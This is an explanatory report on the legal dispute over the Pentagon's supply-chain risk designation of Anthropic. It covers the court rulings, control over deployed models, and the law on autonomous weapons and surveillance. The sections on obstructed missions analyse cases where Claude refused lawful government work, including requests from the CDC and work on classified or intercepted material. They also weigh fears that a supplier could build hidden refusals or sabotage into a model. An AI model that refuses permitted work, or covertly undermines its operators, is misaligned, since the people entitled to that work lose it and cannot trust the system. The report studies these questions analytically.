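As early as April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit told both sides in its *Order* (2026) to address whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models "before or after the models, or updates to them, are delivered". The judges also noted that the department relied on Anthropic for regular updates and that Claude contained safeguards against uses the company considered harmful.

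Two of the three judges upheld the designation on 25 September. They wrote that Anthropic itself admitted that it "encodes restrictions into Claude" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). They concluded that the department "reasonably feared" that the company might alter Claude's design to stop it performing national security work. By then, the government had abandoned its claim about models already in use. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The judges also relied on Claude's past refusals and on a broad reading of the word "manipulate" in the statute.

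The two courts therefore disagree about whether influence over a model's design is enough to make a supplier a security risk, not about whether Anthropic could remotely switch Claude off on a classified network. Anthropic also can't send a new version directly to the military's systems, as the word "push" might suggest. The department has to test and install each new Claude model. Its approval is a safeguard against unwanted changes, though a weaker one against changes its testers fail to notice.

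A supplier's influence over the design could stop an operation only indirectly, through a refusal or fault already in the model when the department approved it. This is the most plausible form of the sudden shutdown that Judge Gregory Katsas feared in the majority opinion. Bloomberg Government reported that during the May argument he also worried that the model was "still unpredictable". That problem is separate from a supplier's control, because a model can fail in an unforeseen situation even when its maker has accepted every lawful use and wants it to succeed.

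Anthropic proposed narrower solutions. It had offered contract language disclaiming any veto over operations, and in its appeal brief it suggested acceptance criteria that a model would have to meet before the department took delivery. The contract language would have helped little against a hidden guardrail, but acceptance criteria would address that problem more directly, at least for tasks the department thought to test.

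### Who runs the model

A supplier's ability to change or stop a model during an operation depends on whether it runs the model itself, has a cloud contractor run it, or gives the weights to the government.

A supplier that serves a model from systems under its control can change the model, tighten the filters or end the service immediately. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government used its export-control powers to prohibit foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, so it shut off access for everyone, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026). Mythos 5, a less restricted model, went offline with it, as Reuters reported in a story excerpted in West Coast Stat Views' *Another one of those stories that we really need Patrick Boyle for* (2026). The government caused this interruption,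 but a military unit that depended on the same public service would still have lost its model with no time to prepare a replacement.

When a cloud contractor hosts a model, as Amazon did with Claude Gov, the supplier loses the power to change or stop it, and the contractor gains much of that power. Amazon could not easily retrain Claude, but a data centre's operator can shut down its computers, deliberately or by mistake. Amazon Web Services is also one of two companies that own at least 10% of Anthropic, according to the ownership disclosure in Anthropic's brief. There is no sign that Amazon would interfere on Anthropic's behalf, and the Pentagon chose Amazon as a supplier in its own right in May. But an official who fears that any private company might stop an operation has more reason to worry about the host than about the company that trained the model.

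OpenAI's agreement may fall between these two arrangements. OpenAI says it has discretion over its filters. If that lets it adjust them on the classified network while people are using the model, it has a form of real-time control that Anthropic lacked.

The government gains the most independence by holding the weights and running the model on its own computers, because no outside company could then stop the model. If the department also had the legal right to modify the model, it could try to train out unwanted refusals without waiting for the supplier. Open models, such as Nvidia's, make this easier because their makers release the weights.

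If the department held a model's weights, it would still need enough computers, engineers who can retrain the model without damaging its other abilities, and the right to make changes. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the department needs AI systems it can modify and upgrade, but has followed a conflicted strategy for acquiring the intellectual property rights. Holding the weights would not reveal a behaviour hidden in them or oblige the supplier to hand over its next model.

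### Starlink and Microsoft

Two companies outside this dispute have each used live control over a service that a foreign military relied on. The better known is SpaceX, whose Starlink satellites connected Ukrainian forces to the internet after Russia's invasion in 2022.

Accounts of what happened that September have changed. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Isaacson later corrected this, saying that coverage there had never been on and that Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to extend it. In July 2025 Reuters reported a more serious episode. People familiar with the matter said that Musk had ordered coverage cut during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, in areas including parts of the Kherson region. At least a hundred terminals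 lost service, and troops lost contact with drones watching Russian forces. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Microsoft's case is better documented because the company announced its action. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The company examined its own business records, without reading the customer's files, and found evidence supporting parts of the report. In September its president, Brad Smith, announced that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

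SpaceX and Microsoft could cut off service because they ran it themselves. If Reuters is right about Kherson, troops lost their connection because their terminals constantly needed SpaceX's network. Claude Gov had no such link to Anthropic, so neither case supports the claim that Anthropic could have stopped the model during a raid.

The cases are more relevant to the companies that host military models. Microsoft, which cut off a customer for breaking its terms, is now one of the Pentagon's suppliers for classified networks, as are Amazon and Oracle. A host can use billing and storage records to detect activity that Anthropic could not see on a classified system. But a host on a classified network may have far less freedom to act than Microsoft had, because American officials control who can enter the network and can require continuous service in the contract. SpaceX is also a supplier for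 these networks, providing Grok, and its ability to change or stop that model also depends on who runs it.

Musk's refusal to extend coverage to Crimea is a closer parallel to Anthropic's position, because the supplier objected to the customer's purpose and declined to provide the capability. An AI company could similarly refuse to supply its next model or to permit a new use. That could hamper a planned operation, but the copy already on the network would continue to work.

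Claude remained in use after Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out, including in the war with Iran. The company therefore had both a grievance and an opportunity to sabotage an operation through any hidden control it had. In August the district court found that the government had identified no articulable basis to believe that Anthropic had ever tried to interfere.

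## Whether restrictions have obstructed real missions

Officials, government lawyers and judges have cited four episodes as evidence that Anthropic's restrictions interfere with government work. In two, Claude refused requests, apparently because of its general safety training or filters. The other two were conversations, one about a hypothetical missile attack and one about the raid in Venezuela, and neither seems to have stopped or delayed an operation. On the public evidence, Anthropic's two exceptions did not cause a mission to fail in any of the four episodes.

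| Episode | Version of Claude | Kind of restriction | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 2025 | Commercial | Trained refusal or filter | Claude refused some prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access |
| Refusals cited by the appeals court (these may include the first case) | Not named, probably commercial | Restrictions built into the model | Claude did not perform some requested tasks |
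| Meeting of 4 December 2025 | None in use | Contract term | None, because the attack was hypothetical |
| Raid in Venezuela, January 2026 | Supplied through Palantir | Contract term, if any | No known interruption |

### The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which has no part in military operations. Government lawyers repeatedly brought up the incident in the California case, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and Michael discussed it in both of his sworn declarations that March.

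The two sides largely agree about what happened. In emails between Amodei and Michael over the winter, Anthropic's side wrote that the CDC had been using "our commercial model" and that the issue was "now almost resolved". Ramasamy told the court that the company acted promptly once it learned of the problem, working with its partners and the government to make Claude usable in a way that suited the CDC's "mission and expertise". Judge Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or carelessly, or was unhappy with the solution.

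Lin did not describe the prompts. Anthropic blocks Claude from helping to make biological weapons, and legitimate questions from scientists who study dangerous infections could easily trigger such a safeguard. That would explain the refusals, but it is only an inference. It is also unclear whether the model refused or a filter blocked the response, since the commercial product has both kinds of safeguard.

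The incident supports part of the Pentagon's argument. Claude refused lawful work for a government agency, apparently without anyone at Anthropic deciding to obstruct it, and the company could not help until it learned of the problem. A military unit with only minutes to act could not have waited for that. However, an all-lawful-use term would not have prevented the refusals, because they came from the product itself. The CDC's work also had no evident connection to autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The agency needed a version of Claude suited to its work, which Anthropic had tried to give military and intelligence customers with Claude Gov.

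### Refusals to other government users

The appeals court in Washington gave Claude's refusals more weight than Lin did. Judge Katsas wrote in the majority opinion that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". He did not name the users, the tasks or the version of Claude in his opening summary of the evidence.

PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary on the ruling from a conservative website, lists three kinds of refused request from the appellate record: threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. It misidentifies the author of the majority opinion, so its details should be treated with some caution. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's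 analysis, mentions only evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. That agency may well be the CDC. If so, the two courts were partly discussing the same incident.

A commercial model could plausibly mishandle all three kinds of request on PJ Media's list. A model trained for the public may treat a document marked secret as a leak. It may also treat an intercepted conversation about a bombing as a request for help with violence, when the analyst only wants a translation or a summary. Such failures could delay lawful intelligence work at an agency that depended on the model.

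Anthropic knew about this kind of problem by June 2025, when it announced Claude Gov. It said that it had built the models on "direct feedback" from government customers and that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". The Washington Times (2025) reported that the company also expected agencies to use the models for threat assessment. Claude Gov was therefore meant to do at least two of the three kinds of work on the list. The refusals probably came from commercial models, some of them before Claude Gov existed, but neither account dates them, and Claude Gov may still refuse some requests.

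According to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, Katsas cited the refusals in arguing that the department had reason to worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. He reasoned that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training".

The known refusals support only part of that reasoning. They show that Anthropic's training can make a model decline a task that a government user wants done, but not that the company had trained Claude to enforce the two exceptions. Neither exception prohibits reading classified documents or assessing foreign threats, so a model that refused such work was stricter than they required. Anthropic responded by training a model that would refuse less. Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing the defence policy.

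General training and the two exceptions can overlap. The majority opinion quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that Claude learns to balance helpfulness against avoiding harm and to respect "individual privacy and political freedom". A model trained on those principles might refuse to compile files on thousands of Americans even if the contract did not mention surveillance. An official would have trouble telling whether that refusal came from general training or from Anthropic's particular objection to mass surveillance. This risk to the department is plausible, but none of the refusals described in these accounts is of that kind.

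These incidents also cannot show how often Claude refuses military requests. To calculate a rate, investigators would need to know how many similar requests Claude completed and whether users were entitled to make the ones it refused. Anthropic wrote in its complaint that Claude was reportedly the department's most widely used frontier model. The handful of known refusals could therefore be a tiny share of all requests, but users may also have left other refusals unreported.

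The department could readily count refusals because it already tests each version of Claude before approving it. It could record refusals separately from wrong answers and break down the results by type of lawful task. An average across all tasks would be less useful, because a model that wrote every supply report but refused half of the requests involving intercepted messages might still score well. Lin described the testing in detail but cited no refusal rate from it.

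### The meeting of 4 December 2025

In his sworn account of this meeting, Michael claimed little more than that the department would have to call Anthropic for an exception. He gave a much fuller account on the Ruthless podcast, which the military blogger CDR Salamander (2026) transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*.

In that version, Michael first described a drone swarm approaching a military base where a thousand soldiers were asleep, with AI separating the real drones from the decoys and pointing a laser at the real ones. Anthropic's representatives replied that they could probably "work on that". He then described a Chinese hypersonic missile that the military had two minutes to shoot down from space, and the answer was "call me". Michael said that 20 people had been in the room, including former soldiers who were "about to lose it", and that Anthropic later denied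 the exchange.

This differs from Michael's account on the All-In podcast in March, in which Anthropic offered him exceptions for both attacks. He may have merged several conversations, since the negotiations lasted three months. The difference matters because a written exception would let the crew fire and a duty to telephone would not. Other people in the room could help settle what Anthropic said, but Lin cited only Michael's declaration when she described the exchange.

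Even on Michael's account, no mission was under way and nobody had to call Anthropic. The meeting is evidence of how the company might have applied its restrictions if the department had accepted them as they stood that day. A contract that required a call during a two-minute attack would have been unworkable, so an official who heard such an answer had good reason to object.

Michael also told the podcast that the contract he inherited had 25 pages of restrictions, including bans on using AI for battlefield management and for defence against a missile attack. If he described it accurately, the old terms seriously obstructed planning. His complaint about that contract is stronger than his case against the two exceptions that remained in dispute, because the old terms were much broader.

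### The question about Venezuela

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that Anthropic submitted press reports to the appeals court saying the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also notes that Anthropic submitted the reports that identified the operation. In his declaration of 17 March, Michael said only that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor that supports military operations.

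Descriptions of this comment differ a good deal. Lin wrote that the administrative record did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the work, had moral or legal objections, or meant something else. Katsas described a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an "ongoing" operation. Steptoe went further and wrote that Anthropic had asserted a "potential" operation would violate its terms. Only an objection made before or during the raid could have disrupted it. On the All-In podcast, Michael himself said Anthropic had asked whether Claude had been used, which suggests that the raid was already over.

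Michael's own memorandum also makes it hard to see what a contractual dispute would have been about. He complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use "clearly permitted under the Terms of Service" of the agreement with the prime contractor. There is no public sign that the raid involved mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that selected and attacked people without human approval, so neither exception seems to have applied. Both sides accept that before the department acted against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to Claude's use in that situation. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop that use. The company suggested to the appeals court that the episode was a misunderstanding.

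The executive's question damaged the department's trust. Bot Mutiny quotes Michael as writing that it "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". A commander with such doubts might leave Claude out of the next operation, even though Anthropic could not switch it off on a classified network. That would harm the military, but asking about past use is a very different kind of interference from a model failing during a raid. The appeals court did not have to decide whether the question had endangered anyone because, as Steptoe explains, it considered only whether Hegseth's judgement of the risk was reasonable.

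### Routine use and customers' feedback

Amodei said he knew of no case in which the two exceptions had held up the military's use of Claude. This is fairly weak evidence, because Anthropic cannot see what military users ask the model.

The government's failure to name a mission that the restrictions obstructed matters more. It has access to the users and the systems, and it had strong reason to produce an example during the lawsuits. Secrecy does not fully explain the lack of one in the California case, since Lin noted that the government had filed the entire administrative record publicly. Officials could have kept a classified or embarrassing failure out of that record, but that would have meant withholding some of their best evidence.

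Before 2 March 2026, the department had identified no supply-chain risk from Anthropic. Ramasamy told the court that, apart from the negotiations over restrictions, the company had "only ever received positive feedback" from government customers about Claude's performance. Lin treated this as undisputed.

Taken literally, that statement is hard to reconcile with the refusals at the CDC and seems at odds with Anthropic's own announcement that customers' feedback had helped it build models that refuse less. Perhaps customers reported refusals as requests for improvement and were satisfied with the response. Ramasamy's statement is therefore reasonable evidence that customers liked Claude overall, but not that Claude did everything they asked.

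The department also chose not to review Claude's uses system by system. Such a review might have shown which systems, if any, the exceptions had impeded, and whether the department could have kept Claude for the rest. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the appeals court accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" instead. The court thought he could reasonably avoid the time and expense of a review.

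### Claude in the Iran war

The war with Iran is the largest publicly known test of Claude in a conflict while the exceptions were in force. In March the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the United States was using Claude in the fighting and wanted to use it more. Claude was still in use in the war in April, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. According to the BBC's sources, this use continued until late September.

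The war is good evidence against the broad claim that a model with these restrictions cannot support combat operations. If the restrictions had repeatedly obstructed the military, the department should have had new examples by 3 June, when Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation. Steptoe's and National Law Review's accounts of the appeals ruling do not mention a refusal during the war.

Commanders may have kept using Claude despite its faults because the department had no ready substitute when the war began, so continued use does not prove that they were satisfied. Continued use also does not show that Claude's answers were accurate, which is a separate question from whether Claude refused requests.

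The war was a weak test of the ban on lethal autonomous warfare. Fox News (2026) reported that the US military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict but said that humans made the final decisions. If a person approved every attack, the ban did not prohibit anything the military was doing. It could become a serious obstacle in a later war if, for example, drones had to choose and attack targets after losing contact with their operators.

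### Operations that planners never propose

A restriction can also hamper the military without producing a refusal, because planners may avoid the forbidden use from the start. The blogger CDR Salamander compares Anthropic's terms with the "national caveats" of the war in Afghanistan, the limits that allied governments set on how commanders could use their troops. Salamander, who had to plan around these limits at the coalition's headquarters in Kabul, gives the example of a district with 2,500 allied troops, only 100 of whom could go on combat missions. Commanders there could still run operations, but a list of failed missions would omit any they never proposed because of the caveats.

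The comparison fits the 25 pages of restrictions that Michael described better than it fits Anthropic's two exceptions. The caveats in the Kabul example kept nearly all the troops out of combat, but Anthropic's exceptions left Claude available for much of what the military was using it for. The exceptions could still affect planning for future autonomous weapons, especially if developers had to choose a model years before the weapon entered service.

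The surveillance exception is more likely to have blocked something the department already wanted to do, because Michael reportedly pressed Anthropic to the end to allow analysis of bulk data on Americans. Officials have not publicly identified a mission that suffered because Claude was unavailable for this work. If they had one in mind, the exception would have blocked it by design, since Anthropic meant it to cover even lawful surveillance.

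## Whether existing law already limits the disputed uses

The law already governs how the military uses AI, and Pentagon officials say this makes suppliers' limits unnecessary, but the law permits much of what Anthropic excluded. After a review by its own senior officials, the department may field weapons that select and attack targets without a person's approval. It may also buy records of Americans' movements, although police need a warrant to demand similar records from a phone company. Several of the rules on these uses are the department's own policies, which it can change without an act of Congress.

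### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator watches it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

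Designers must make autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the Department of War's summary. The weapons must prove reliable under realistic conditions, and their users must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop the attack or request instructions from an operator.

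Many autonomous weapons also need senior approval, once before formal development and again before deployment. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, and the under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, holds that last post, so he is one of the officials the directive relies on to stop an unsuitable weapon. This is not improper, but it's still the department reviewing its own weapons.

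Some weapons are exempt from the review, including supervised systems that target equipment rather than people and defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks (DefenseScoop, 2023). The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that senior officials can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The exemption for defensive systems is relevant to the missile question that Michael put to Dario Amodei, because the department already had a rule for weapons that need to fire before a person can approve each shot.

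The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and the version before the 2023 revision did not require a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written shortly before the revision, explained that the phrase appeared nowhere in the department's policy. The revision kept the same basic standard of human judgement.

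Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised both versions for leaving "appropriate levels" of judgement undefined. American officials have defended the vagueness, arguing that no single level suits every weapon. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open sea does need less supervision than a drone looking for fighters in a town. But a standard this flexible gives a reviewer little reason to refuse a weapon that commanders badly want. Anthropic's exception was much stricter, because it would have kept Claude out of fully autonomous weapons even after the department had approved them.

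The directive also barely covers models that recommend targets to an officer. Such a model may strongly influence who dies without being part of a weapon that selects its own targets. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued that the department should update its definitions because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

### What changed in 2026

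The department can change the directive on its own authority, but the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires it to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of a change.

In April 2026 the military revised its related doctrine on choosing targets without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as having a human in the loop, but anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". It warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

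A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This may well describe present practice, but it is a weak promise about the future because the directive requires less and the department's own doctrine shows that it expects the practice to change.

In a national security memorandum in early June, President Trump told Hegseth to update a department directive (Edwards 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). A Spanish version of the Bloomberg report, Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, identifies the directive's subject as autonomy in weapons and gives the deadline as 90 days, which ran out in early September. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. The directive's 2023 text was apparently still current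 in mid-August.

An update could either tighten or loosen the directive, which OpenAI's contract cites.

### What the law of armed conflict adds

The law of armed conflict binds the United States whatever the directive requires. Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian property. They may not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. Military lawyers must also review a new weapon for legality, even when an urgent waiver lifts the directive's requirement for senior review.

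No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, and the law of war does not require a person to approve every attack. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* interprets that law as imposing obligations on people, not on weapons. A commander who launches an autonomous drone must therefore have good grounds to expect it to attack lawful targets in that place and at that time. The commander may have such grounds if the drone is hunting tanks in an empty desert. They would be much harder to find in a city, where the drone would have to distinguish a fighter from an armed civilian.

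This partly supports the officials' argument. A model that often mistook civilians for soldiers would be unlawful to use in many attacks, even if its supplier had not prohibited that use. But if the law is the only limit, the commander and the department's testers judge whether the model is reliable enough, and Anthropic wanted to make that judgement itself before anybody built the weapon.

### Surveillance law and data from brokers

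The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a warrant to search a person's home or phone. Courts long held that this protection does not cover records that people give to a business, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for phone location records. It held that police needed a warrant to obtain a week or more of a suspect's location records from a phone company, because such records can reveal so much about a person's life.

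The police in *Carpenter* had compelled the company to hand over the records. The court did not consider government purchases of similar data from brokers, and it expressly left aside collection for national security. In their brief, the ACLU and CDT described the Defense Intelligence Agency's purchases of location data. The agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant for data it bought. Privacy advocates object that purchased data reveals just as much about the person being tracked.

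Congress wrote the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 mainly to control wiretaps and similar monitoring. To wiretap an American inside the United States for foreign intelligence, the government generally has to show a special court that the person is probably an agent of a foreign power. The act generally doesn't cover buying existing data, because a purchase is not a wiretap. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts what phone and internet companies may give the government, but most data brokers aren't phone or internet companies, so an app can sell a user's location to a broker, who can sell it to the Pentagon.

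Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs much of the remaining intelligence work. It allows agencies to collect information about Americans only for certain purposes and under procedures that the attorney general has approved. Under the Pentagon's procedures, in Manual 5240.01, information counts as publicly available if the public can get it "by subscription or purchase", so a data broker's file on a million phones can qualify. The manual adds safeguards for large or sensitive collections, but approval comes from within the department. A president can amend the order without Congress, and the department can revise the manual with the attorney general's approval.

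A report declassified in 2023 by the government, from a panel advising the Director of National Intelligence, found that purchased data covers nearly everyone and includes details that agencies could once have obtained only by targeting a particular person. Amodei's argument that AI has overtaken the law therefore has support from inside the government, at least on purchased data.

### A model that joins the records

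Suppose a Pentagon intelligence office suspects that someone living near a naval base is reporting ship movements to a foreign government. The office buys six months of location records for 300,000 phones in the area, buys browsing records that advertisers gathered from the same phones, and collects public social media posts. A model on the classified network finds where each phone is at night and uses the address to find the owner's name. It then uses the location records, browsing records and posts to rank the residents by how suspicious they look.

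The office's lawyers would probably argue that the Fourth Amendment did not require a warrant, because the office bought the records on the open market and the posts were public. A resident's lawyer would answer that the finished profiles reveal at least as much as the records in *Carpenter*, but that case doesn't settle the argument. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act probably would not apply, since nobody tapped a phone.

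Catching spies is a legitimate purpose under Executive Order 12333. The manual would require the office to consider how many Americans the data covered and how sensitive it was, and a senior official might have to approve the collection. If that official agreed, the work could begin without review by a judge.

The Privacy Act of 1974 might be a bigger obstacle. It limits the records federal agencies can keep of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which include worship and political speech. A profile showing that a resident attends a mosque and opposes the war with Iran could break that rule unless an exception applied, such as the one for authorised law enforcement. The office could tell the model to leave such details out, but the location data would still show the resident's Friday visits to the mosque.

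Suppose an official asks the same model for everyone who attended a protest outside the base. The manual forbids collecting information about Americans solely to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects, so this request should fail. But the office already has the data, and the software would work in the same way. The search's legality depends largely on its purpose, which the official enters in a form and the model cannot verify.

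Most of these rules govern how the government obtained each record and why it wanted it. They restrict joining the records much less, and AI makes that step easy. Under an all-lawful-use term, the office could begin the spy search once its lawyers approved. Anthropic's exception would probably have forbidden the search, because surveillance of 300,000 people is "mass" surveillance in any ordinary sense. The exception would thus have added a real limit, but it would also have blocked a search for an actual spy.

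Trump's June memorandum does not restrict surveillance that existing law allows. Edwards reported that it prohibits using AI for "unlawful surveillance", which was already illegal.

### Who would find out about a breach

On a classified network, the department holds nearly all the evidence of how people use a model, and Anthropic could not see it.

A military lawyer may be the first person able to object. Lawyers advise commanders on targets and intelligence offices on collection. They have the clearances to see both, but they also work for the organisation they advise. Hegseth replaced the senior lawyers of the Army and Air Force in February 2025 and said he did not want such lawyers to be roadblocks to the president's orders. In September 2026 he set a 10-day target for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.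 That may be enough time for a thorough review of a weapon that resembles one lawyers already know, but a new autonomous system could be much harder to assess.

The department's inspector general can investigate classified programmes and interview the people who run them. The law lets the defence secretary stop an investigation to protect sensitive operations or intelligence, but Congress must then receive notice. Trump dismissed the inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen at other agencies. The office still investigated Hegseth that year for sharing strike plans on Signal, a commercial messaging app, and found that he had broken department policy. It could do so because officials had mistakenly added a journalist to the chat, and he published the messages. A database search would not become public in this way because it involves no group chat to which an outsider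 could be added.

Courts depend even more on people outside the government knowing what it has done. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had monitored them. The residents near the naval base would face the same difficulty, because they would not know that the office had bought their records, and the purchase would be hard to prove without classified documents.

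The National Security Agency's collection of phone records, which the ACLU and CDT cited as a warning about secret law, shows how these checks can fail together. The surveillance court accepted the government's reading of the law and repeatedly approved the programme, and members of the intelligence committees knew of it. The programme became public only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked a court order. Two years later, a federal appeals court ruled that the statute the government had relied on had never authorised the programme.

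An unlawful attack is more likely to come to light, because it leaves victims and wreckage. The Pentagon announced an investigation after a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children, Bloomberg reported. The report did not attribute the strike to AI. But to learn whether a model had contributed to such a strike, investigators would still need records of what the model recommended and what the operator did next.

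Congressional committees can demand those records, hold secret hearings and cut funding. But Elizabeth Warren's request for the full text of the May contracts shows that they may not know even the basic terms. Trump has also told contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their government work, and to cooperate with the White House on those requests, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. That could slow a committee that tried to question a supplier directly.

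Congressional oversight may soon increase. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, plans to restore its investigations subcommittee and examine contracts with private companies, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

### The bills of 2026

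Congress had already begun to legislate on military AI. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which Congress passes every year to set defence policy, contained nearly two dozen provisions on military AI for fiscal year 2026, including one on waivers for autonomous weapons (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). Many of those provisions aimed to speed up adoption. In June 2026 several senators, most of them Democrats, proposed firmer limits.

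U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would require weapons to let a commander supervise and stop an attack. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to certify any weapon able to attack without supervision, and test it again after a significant software update. Operators could report faults without fear of reprisal. The Pentagon would log failures and near misses in a database modelled on aviation safety reporting, and brief Congress on them twice a year.

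The bill would therefore give overseers some of the evidence they now lack. Its design rules are weaker, because several apply only "when appropriate given system design" and all of them apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". A department that wanted an unsupervised weapon could argue that supervision was impractical. The bill also states that it does not prohibit systems that intercept incoming threats under human supervision, which would have answered much of Michael's missile question.

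Adam Schiff's Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, is stricter. It would make a named commander accountable for every attack or type of attack, however much AI had contributed to choosing the target. The bill covers weapon systems that use AI to recommend or prioritise targets, as well as those that fire on their own. A drone that lost contact with its operator could not attack targets that no operator had selected. This would prohibit one of the main things militaries want from autonomy, which is for drones to keep attacking new targets when an enemy jams their radio links.

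Schiff also tied the rules to the Pentagon's AI ethics principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so the department could not loosen that requirement by rewriting the principles. The published extracts of OpenAI's contract contain no similar clause.

Neither bill has become law, but the Senate Armed Services Committee put similar rules into its draft of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text mostly follows a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons and borrows heavily from Kelly's. It would write the directive's review process into statute, require records of how a weapon chose its targets, and ban the use of AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee's Republican majority accepted the language.

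The draft would not ban autonomous weapons either, and it urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement and specify in more detail what a weapon must allow its operators to do. The testing office would have to check that weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave it unable to pay for the tests.

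The draft would prohibit using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Read literally, the ban would stop the search near the naval base and protect foreigners living in the country as well as citizens. The Arms Control Association found the committee's protections less specific than those in the rival Democratic bills. Exceptions and definitions will determine whether the ban covers purchased data. The draft also requires privacy impact assessments, according to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*.

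According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, an early House committee text would instead have the Pentagon write or revise its own guidelines for AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences the use of force. This would address the models that the directive largely leaves out, but the department would still write the rules. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the armed services committees to go further and guarantee in the act that service members make the final decision to use lethal autonomous weapons.

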